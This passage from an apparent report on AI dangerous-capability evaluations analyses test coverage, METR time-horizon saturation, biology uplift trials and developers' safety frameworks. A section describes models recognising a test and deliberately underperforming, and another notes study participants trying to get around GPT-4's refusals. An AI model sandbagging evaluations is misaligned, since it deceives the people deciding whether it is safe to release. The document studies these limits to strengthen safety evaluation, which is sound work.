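| Steady up to level 10 | Almost never | Just under 10% |
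| Thin above level 6 (k falls to 0.1) | About 10% | About 40% |
| Thin above level 6, with the threshold higher still | Over 80% | Over 80% |

With steady coverage, evaluators who notice the crossing take an average of 0.5 steps after it to do so with the better tests and 1.5 with the worse ones. When there are fewer tests above level 6, evaluators have most of their chance to detect the crossing between levels 5 and 6, and those who miss it there may never notice it. In the last row, good tests at lower levels don't help, because a pass at level 6 can't show that a system is above a threshold of, say, 8.

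A gap in the hard tests also distorts the trend. If k is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, a system at level 8 gets an average estimate of 5.8, and a system at level 10 gets 6.4. The real increase is two levels, but the evaluators see a rise of 0.6 and could easily conclude that progress has slowed. Running the same tests again won't correct the estimates, because in this model a system's results on unchanged tests stay the same.

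Moving all the tests above the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because detection comes about one step later when coverage is thin below level 6 and good above it than when coverage is steady. Evaluators also get little warning that a system is approaching the threshold. The paper recommends splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated current level and tests of greater dangers. It also warns that competition could push developers to invest less in tests just as harder ones become necessary.

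The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. Real capabilities don't fall on one scale, tests can give false positives, and nobody has worked out r(u) for an actual test suite. Despite these objections, the paper still supports the modest conclusion that a company needs working tests at and above its threshold, and that good results from tests well below it can't replace them.

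### Saturation and METR's time horizons

A test is saturated when models complete nearly all of its tasks. The score then gives a lower bound on capability but little information about how much higher the true level is. METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-documented case.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve shows the model's success rate falling as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that rate crosses 50%. Locating the horizon requires both shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer tasks that it usually fails.

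| Anthropic model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Ajeya Cotra of METR attributes the width of the Opus 4.6 interval to near-saturation. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she gives the interval's lower end as 5.3 hours and adds that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guessed rather than measured. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

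When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Five tasks are too few to show whether a model succeeds more than half the time at that length. If the tasks are independent, a model that completes three of the five has a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95% for its success rate. The interval still includes 50% if the model completes all five (lower limit 48%) or none (upper limit 52%). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

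METR calculates its intervals by resampling its own tasks (METR 2026), so they don't account for tasks that the suite never contained. The Mythos Preview interval is proportionally narrower than the other two, but this is not necessarily an improvement. The 228 tasks also resemble one another to some extent, since METR (2026) counts about 80 families among roughly 230 tasks.

The upper end of the interval matters most for a clearance. Suppose a company's threshold were a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, about a working week. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both well below that, but neither model could pass the bound rule, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out a 40-hour horizon. This doesn't mean that either model probably had one.

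Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite is saturated only at the 50% level. Models still fail often enough for it to measure the length of task they complete 80% or 95% of the time. This is a fair point if a threat requires reliability, as it might when one mistake would expose an attacker, but it is less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks and that a few broken tasks would affect the result more.

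### Biases in the time-horizon scale

The intervals leave out some errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to test how errors in the human completion times affect the results. Treating the times as uncertain widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change an estimate of 12 hours to about 5 or 28. Counting the humans' failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Running the AI models more often would not correct these errors, because they come from the human times used to calculate the horizons.

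The choice of tasks also changes the estimates, even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AIs. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.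 A company that judges its safety margin by the ratio of the threshold to the current horizon could badly misjudge how much progress an AI would need to reach the threshold.

Longer tasks would tighten the upper bounds, but they are expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. One attempt at each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $160,000, before anyone had tested a model. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off from their jobs.

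METR has nevertheless extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

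Open-ended tasks like these leave room for models to improve and are closer to real research, but they need human graders, whose disagreements add noise. Longer and harder tasks address saturation, but a poor result can still come from weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt. Weak elicitation may be harder to spot when the work is longer and nobody knows what a good result from the model would look like.

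### Models that recognize a test

A model might also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats this possibility as a limit on its own evidence. Repeating the test can't average out this error, because the model has the same reason to underperform on every run.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model above the threshold would underperform throughout the test. Then the test can't detect more than 90% of such models, however many tasks it has. If a harmless model always passes, the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't fall below 0.1. A company that starts from even odds and considers a missed capability 100 times as bad as a false alarm needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower to clear a model, which it can't reach by adding tasks.

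To get below that floor, the company needs evidence that the model performed as well as it could. One approach is to train the model directly on the tasks, which could bring out abilities it didn't show in testing. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. It wouldn't work for skills no human has, since nobody could provide the examples.

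Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In the example above, evidence that cut the chance of underperformance from 10% to 1% would lower the floor to 0.01, just low enough to clear the model if the test were otherwise perfect.

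## What a null result means in trials with human participants

Most capability evaluations measure what a model does on its own, but misuse thresholds usually concern what a person could do with the model's help. A company can measure that help directly in an uplift trial.

The organizers randomly assign participants to two groups. The control group attempts a set of tasks with only the internet, and the other group also has the model. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for parts of a dangerous project, and ideally the graders don't know which group each person was in. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, or the ratio of one to the other. Without the control group, the organizers couldn't separate the model's contribution from what people would have managed anyway.

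The usual null hypothesis is that the model provides no uplift. As with Heron's score, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a large effect, so clearing the model requires an upper confidence bound on the uplift and a limit, set in advance, on how much uplift is acceptable.

### Why uplift trials have low power

Participants are expensive, because they need pay, training and supervision for hours or weeks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives another reason to keep numbers down, which is that every run of such a study exposes more people to information about making biological threats. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven developers, lists only one trial, in which Anthropic used groups of eight to ten people. (The table leaves out OpenAI's study.)

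People also differ a lot in skill, and those differences hide the model's effect. When the outcome is a score, the smallest average difference a trial would detect 80% of the time is roughly 2.5 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people in each group. That is 0.7 standard deviations with 25 people per group and 1.1 with 10.

Some participants who are given the model barely use it, and a few in OpenAI's trial never did. If a fifth of the group ignored the model, the measured uplift would shrink by about a fifth, and the trial would need roughly 1.6 times as many people to detect it. OpenAI argues that real attackers might also neglect a useful tool. That is reasonable if the trial is meant to show what typical users would do, but less so if it is meant to show what a determined user could do.

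Even a large trial yields little information when few participants succeed. The precision of a ratio between two low success rates depends almost entirely on the number of successes, so a trial with 150 participants and nine successes can give only a rough estimate of that ratio.

Finally, a trial can take so long that newer models are released before its results are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory, in which participants worked from June 26 to August 22, 2025. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before it ended. The results came out in February 2026. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview. Its human trials took so long that it ran them on an earlier version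 of the model, and it relied on automated tests to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one.

### What 75 people per group can detect

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and 5% of people would complete the tasks without the model. Let p₁ be the true success rate without the model, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. For a one-sided test at a 5% error rate, the smallest difference that the trial would detect 80% of the time is given by

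p₂ − p₁ = 1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n) + 0.842 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

The first term is how far apart the two observed rates must be to count as significant. If the true difference were only that large, the trial would detect it about half the time. The second term is the additional difference needed to raise the chance of detection to 80%.

Because p₂ appears on both sides, the simplest way to solve the equation is to try values until the two sides agree. If p₂ is 18%, p̄ is 11.5%, the first term is 8.6 percentage points and the second is 4.3. They add up to 12.9 points, almost exactly the 13-point gap between 5% and 18%. The trial can therefore reliably detect a model that makes people about three and a half times as likely to succeed, but not a smaller effect.

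The formula is an approximation. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, requires a true rate of about 19% for the same power. Under that test, if four of the 75 people in the control group succeed, at least 11 in the model group must succeed for the result to be significant. If the model doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, the trial would miss the effect about 77% of the time.

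| People per group | Success rate detected with 80% power | Success rate detected with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 18% | 23% |
| 150 | 13% | 17% |
| 340 | 10% | 12% |
| 600 | 9% | 10% |

The table uses the approximate formula and the same 5% baseline. If a doubling were the smallest effect that mattered, reaching the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take about 1,200 people, eight times as many as in the largest laboratory trial. Clearing a model would require ruling out a doubling, which takes roughly as many people as detecting one.

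### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

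Each person did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", but acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

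OpenAI's Bonferroni correction soon became controversial. OpenAI had compared the groups on five measures for each task and cohort, for a total of 50 comparisons. If the correction divided a 5% significance threshold by 50, the threshold for each comparison was 0.1%. With 25 people per group, an effect that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time would then have been detected only about a quarter of the time.

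OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Marcus called the footnote "extremely dubious" and argued that the correction guards against fishing through many results for a significant one. The study's main purpose was to find out whether the model made people more accurate, and a single test of total accuracy would have answered that.

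Marcus has the stronger argument, especially since OpenAI wrote that false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives in this kind of study. But a statistically significant result would have shown only that the uplift was greater than zero. To clear the model, OpenAI would still need to know how large the uplift might be.

If the footnote applies to the experts, it gives a rough upper bound on their average uplift. When a difference is just significant in a one-sided test, its confidence interval runs from zero to twice the estimate. The experts' uplift was 0.88 points out of ten, so the upper bound would be at most about 1.8. The data would therefore exclude a larger average gain than that, but not one of 1.5. If the students' scores varied about as much as the experts', the upper bound for the students would be about 1.1.

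OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew what size of effect would be meaningful, so it is hard to say whether a gain of 1.5 points would be dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of eight as a sign of greater concern, and in almost every task more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, although the differences were again not significant. The scoring also discarded information. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made an early mistake but got everything else right scored about the same as someone who got nothing right.

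### RAND's red-team study

The research organization RAND published a study in the same period, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Its participants worked in teams, using either a language model or only existing sources of information, and had much more time than OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, RAND concluded that language models did not increase access to information at that time.

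In a study of teams, the sample size is the number of teams, because each team produces one plan. OpenAI says its sample of 100 people was larger than RAND's. If so, RAND had fewer than 50 teams, and its power to detect a difference in plan quality could have been no better than that of OpenAI's comparison of two groups of 25 people. RAND could easily have missed a true improvement of half a standard deviation.

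Walsh also criticized RAND for not saying which models it had tested. A reader therefore can't tell how the result would apply to another model, even one from the same year.

### The wet-lab trial

Both 2024 studies tested whether people could write down what to do. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization Active Site, instead tested laboratory work. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless biology tasks without human guidance. Of the 153, 77 had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

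Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, a ratio of 2.15. They chose the sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters in a separate survey expected lower rates of 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the interval for the ratio was wide enough to include 2.15, so the trial could not exclude the relative uplift it was designed to detect.

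The result is more informative in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about ten points worse with a model to about seven points better. This excludes the 21.6-point gain the trial was planned around, but not a gain of six points, which would nearly double the number of people who succeed. Using the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had 36% power to detect a rise to about 12% and 73% power to detect a rise to about 17%.

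Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, where success was more common, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, but attendance could depend on how well someone was doing. The model group also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

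Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling gives more precision because it assumes that help on one task is evidence about help on another. That assumption is plausible, but it strongly affects the results. The same Bayesian model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although slightly fewer people completed it with AI than without.

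The trial is decent evidence that these models, when used by novices with four hours' training, did not transform what people could do in a laboratory within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence of what better users could have achieved. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

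*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial on computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

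The two results are compatible, because answering a question correctly is only part of doing an experiment. But a company could reach opposite verdicts depending on which trial it used. If its threshold concerns success in physical experiments, the laboratory trial is more relevant but too imprecise to rule out a doubling. The computer-based trial is precise enough to show a large uplift, but it tests an easier substitute for laboratory work.

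### Small expert exercises

Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every release. Anthropic instead relies partly on short exercises with experts, especially for a threshold it calls CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert backing, create new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be below this threshold. In the system card, Anthropic states what result would have been notable for each of its main exercises with people.

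| Exercise | People | Notable result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | More than a dozen | For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4 | Median of 2, and nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists write a virology protocol | 12 with the model, 6 with only the internet | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, out of 18 | 4.3 |
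| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario | 10 with the model, no control group | One credible plan that the model substantially improved, with results distinguishable from earlier models' | None |

The protocol exercise concerns a known virus, so it is more relevant to Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help with known weapons. It also shows that a trial with only twelve people can sometimes be precise enough, if the result is far from the benchmark. Only two participants had fewer than four critical failures, and the best protocol had two. Even if the other scores varied as much as these facts allow, the 95% lower bound on the average would be about three failures, well above the benchmark of 1.8.

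Comparisons between models are less reliable. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those with its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but the groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three.

The scenario exercise is less able to exclude a dangerous capability. If ten people all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, so the model could still enable one in five such people to produce a credible plan. Because the benchmark required only one good plan, the exercise's sensitivity is the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds. If one person in five could succeed with the model, that chance is 89%. If only one in 20 could, the exercise would miss the capability 60% of the time. These figures assume that the graders always recognize a good plan.

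Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a more capable model on November 9. The company again concluded that the model was below CB-2. According to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz, 16 people took part in each of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. No report had yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

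The upper bound on the share of feasible reports would be 17% if all 16 participants in a scenario had submitted separate reports, but the card refers to teams. If people worked in pairs, for example, there would be eight reports per scenario and the bound would be 31%.

Other measures changed more. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Such opinions are weak evidence of uplift. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants without a model became more convinced over time that one would have helped them, while participants with a model became less convinced that it had helped.

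### What would have changed the verdict

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he objects that the exercise doesn't make clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Each new model does a little better, and the company then decides whether it has done well enough to matter. He doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in time.

If the company hasn't chosen a triggering result, nobody can calculate how often a dangerous model would fail to produce one, which seriously weakens the case for clearing a model. A feasibility score of 4 in the next trial could be the first warning sign or another modest improvement.

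The Mythos Preview card partly answers the objection by listing notable results. Passing one gives Anthropic a reason to look more closely, but doesn't automatically change the verdict. In a test of designing biological sequences, which Anthropic considers relevant to CB-2, the model's average beat three-quarters of the human participants. That passed the first of two benchmarks, but the model did not pass the second, which was to beat the best human. Anthropic regards success on this test as necessary but not sufficient for the capability, and still judged the model to be below the threshold.

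The best defense of the exercises is that experts learn more from reading a plan than from recording whether it passed. Ten failures could come from bad luck, tired participants or a model that lacks an essential skill. A significance test can't distinguish these causes, but an expert who reads the plans can see why each one failed. Graders of the Mythos Preview plans independently noticed that the model elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them, and experts who separately probed the model found that it tended to choose complicated approaches over simple ones. If a model repeatedly makes the same basic mistake, its failures are stronger evidence of a real limit than the number of plans alone would provide.

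Anthropic also reports that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, which is partial evidence that the graders' standards were not impossibly high.

But expert judgment can be wrong in ways that more experts wouldn't fix. The forecasters in the laboratory trial expected far more people to succeed than actually did. One of Anthropic's experts warned that the model might seem most helpful outside a person's field because the person couldn't spot its errors. And when experts explain a failure, they are explaining what this model did with these users, who may not have known how to use it well. A better prompt, or a second model that criticizes the first one's plans, could eliminate a recurring mistake.

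Anthropic can keep the experts' detailed judgments and still answer Mowshowitz. Before the exercise, it could state which scores or kinds of plan would change its verdict, and ask the graders to commit to an interpretation of the results before they learn which model produced them. It could also measure the exercise's sensitivity by giving some participants help from a human expert instead of the model, since it compares CB-2 to having continuous access to a world-leading expert. If those participants' plans also scored no higher than 3 out of 10, the low scores would be better explained by the 16-hour limit or the grading than by the model's limitations.

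## How safety frameworks argue that a model is below a threshold

A low score doesn't clear a model on its own, whether it comes from an automated test or a panel of experts. The developer also has to believe certain things about the test, the model's future users and the next few months. The full argument for a clearance has five premises:

1. The tests cover the threat that the threshold describes.
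2. The testers got as much out of the model as a real user could.
3. The model's score was low.
4. The error in the score was small compared with the distance to the threshold.
5. What users can get from the model will not improve much before the next test.

If all five hold, users are unlikely to get above-threshold performance from the model before the company tests again. If one fails, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

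The company knows the score, so only the other four premises are in doubt. If it is 95% sure of each, given that the ones before it hold, it can be only about 81% sure of all four. A statistical error limit applies only to the premise about error.

### What supports each premise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's safety framework, comes close to spelling out this argument. While it was in force, from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic could keep its standard safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), only if it showed that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. This meant that the model was unlikely to reach one without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

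To show that its tests covered the threat, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and serious combinations of attacker, method and harm. It also had to argue that no untested threat carried substantial risk. Expert advice and outside research can support such a claim, but nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete.

A threshold's wording can also leave out a danger. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes models that remove bottlenecks by automating either attacks or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. Under a strict reading of the threshold, OpenAI could correctly clear such a model even though it was dangerous.

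For elicitation, Anthropic had to demonstrate that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get useful enough results from the model. It tested versions without safety training, because attackers might bypass that training or steal the model. This argument is weaker if the researchers don't try hard enough. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year did not use basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing before answering. It thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low.

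Anthropic also had to explain its test results, including low scores, and check during testing that they reflected the model's abilities and not faults in the tests. This check can catch refusals and broken tasks, but only if someone looks at individual failures.

Anthropic informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise a model's scores before the next full round of tests. A new round was due when the model's performance had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic also made some allowance for the possibility that someone would steal a model and improve it, although it said such effects were very hard to estimate.

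None of Anthropic's criteria covered the premise about error. The company had to provide "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills, but it did not have to estimate how far the model's true capability might exceed its score. It could have met every criterion without calculating an upper confidence bound.

### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin that leaves room for capability to grow between tests. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which expresses a performance improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. If a company tests after every fourfold increase, a model that is sixfold below the threshold at one test will still be 1.5-fold below it at the next.

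Using such a buffer requires knowing how dangerous capabilities grow with compute and where the threshold lies on that scale. Anthropic found it could not predict this with confidence. In its 2024 review, it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It then dropped the figure from the policy because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

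A buffer allows for improvement from better prompts and further training, and is separate from a guard band, which allows for measurement error. Suppose a company tests a model called Merlin on 100 independent tasks, with a threshold of 30%. Merlin completes 15, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its score is 22%. The guard band therefore takes up seven of the 15 percentage points between the score and the threshold, leaving a buffer of eight. Treating all 15 points as the buffer would count seven of them twice.

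Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines dangerous levels of capability, called Critical Capability Levels, and uses "early warning evaluations" to detect models that are getting close to them. The company builds in a buffer by setting each evaluation's alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 versions call for regular tests but don't give those intervals.

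When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

Setting an alert below the critical level protects well against sampling error. If the critical level is a 30% success rate and the alert goes off at eight successes in 50 tasks, a model exactly at the critical level has a less than 1% chance of not triggering it. Weak elicitation is a bigger problem, because if a poor set-up halved the model's success rate to 15%, it would fail to trigger the alert about half the time.

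### OpenAI's indicator tests

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. If the model scores below those levels, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

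Running deep dives only on models flagged by the automated tests saves money, but it can reduce sensitivity. Suppose the automated tests flag 90% of models above the threshold, and deep dives correctly identify 90% of the above-threshold models they examine. The process then catches 81%, fewer than either stage would catch alone. OpenAI can limit the loss by setting the indicator levels low, and the group can order a deep dive even after low scores. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work.

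OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", but doesn't say how high either must be. Precision here means the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

To approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds. It still treats the result as a lower bound on capability, because better techniques keep appearing. Clearing a model, however, requires an upper bound. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but gives no method for doing so. It is more specific about models that deliberately underperform, for which it would either find a way to overcome the problem or use a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored.

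If OpenAI wrongly judges a model to be below its High threshold, it may also wrongly clear models that it distills or fine-tunes from that one. It ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these models unless it has reason to think their capability has increased significantly.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) wrote, when it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, which left the models in what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

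Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, no longer contains the 2025 procedure for clearing a model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers whose models cross one make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit to meeting this standard regardless of what competitors do. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks it has crossed any thresholds and why.

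The new version also drops the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as above a threshold if it can't show otherwise. This makes little difference to the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, because Anthropic has promised to keep the relevant protections in place anyway. It matters more for higher thresholds, where the policy no longer defaults to caution when a model's status is uncertain.

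Anthropic also revised its capability threshold definitions three times between April and July 2026, twice for automated research and once for new biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the revised weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says this better reflects the threat it is worried about, which is a good reason to change a threshold. But a model that was below the old threshold isn't necessarily below the new one, so the company needs to check earlier clearances against the revised definition.

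### The EU Code and the missing numbers

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, comes closest to covering all five premises. The code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to match their elicitation to what realistic attackers could do, and to run evaluations rigorously enough that the results are valid within the test, apply outside it and can be reproduced.

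The Code also requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers choose the size of the margin, but it must take into account improvements in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that might fail.

None of these frameworks sets a required statistical power, error rate or confidence interval for clearing a model.

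| Framework | What prompts a closer look | Room for growth or error | How the developer reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A large gain in performance, or six months of improvements | The model must be "sufficiently far" below | A case that the model is below; otherwise Anthropic treats it as above |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No preset test result | No stated margin | Reasoned judgment, published in Risk Reports |
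| OpenAI, April 2025 | Preset scores on automated tests | No stated margin | Judgment based on all the evidence |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert threshold | Built into the alert | An assessment of how close the model is |
| EU Code, 2025 | Risk tiers that the developer defines | A safety margin that the developer chooses | An assessment of whether the risk is acceptable |

A developer could therefore comply with any of them after running 20 tasks or 2,000. A regulator could object to a very weak test under the EU's requirement for rigor, but that requirement doesn't specify in advance how many tasks would be enough.

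### Rule-out tests

Developers often test for a dangerous capability indirectly, using a rule-out test, which checks for something easier that the capability would require. For example, if a model can't answer basic questions about handling a virus, it probably can't guide someone through making a weapon from one. Failing the test is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing it shows only that the developer needs to look further.

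Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic considered both ruled out if a model couldn't carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If the model could, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

The reasoning depends on the claim that any model with the dangerous capability would pass the easier test. The claim can be false if a model's skills are uneven, or if it can reach the dangerous result without the tested skill. A model can also fail an easy test because the test is broken.

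Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. The table gives invented figures for three tests, with a starting probability of 50% that the model is above the threshold.

| Test | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Probability of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, when models are weak | 2% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Easy test, once most models pass | 2% | 5% | 29% |
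| Harder replacement | 30% | 90% | 25% |

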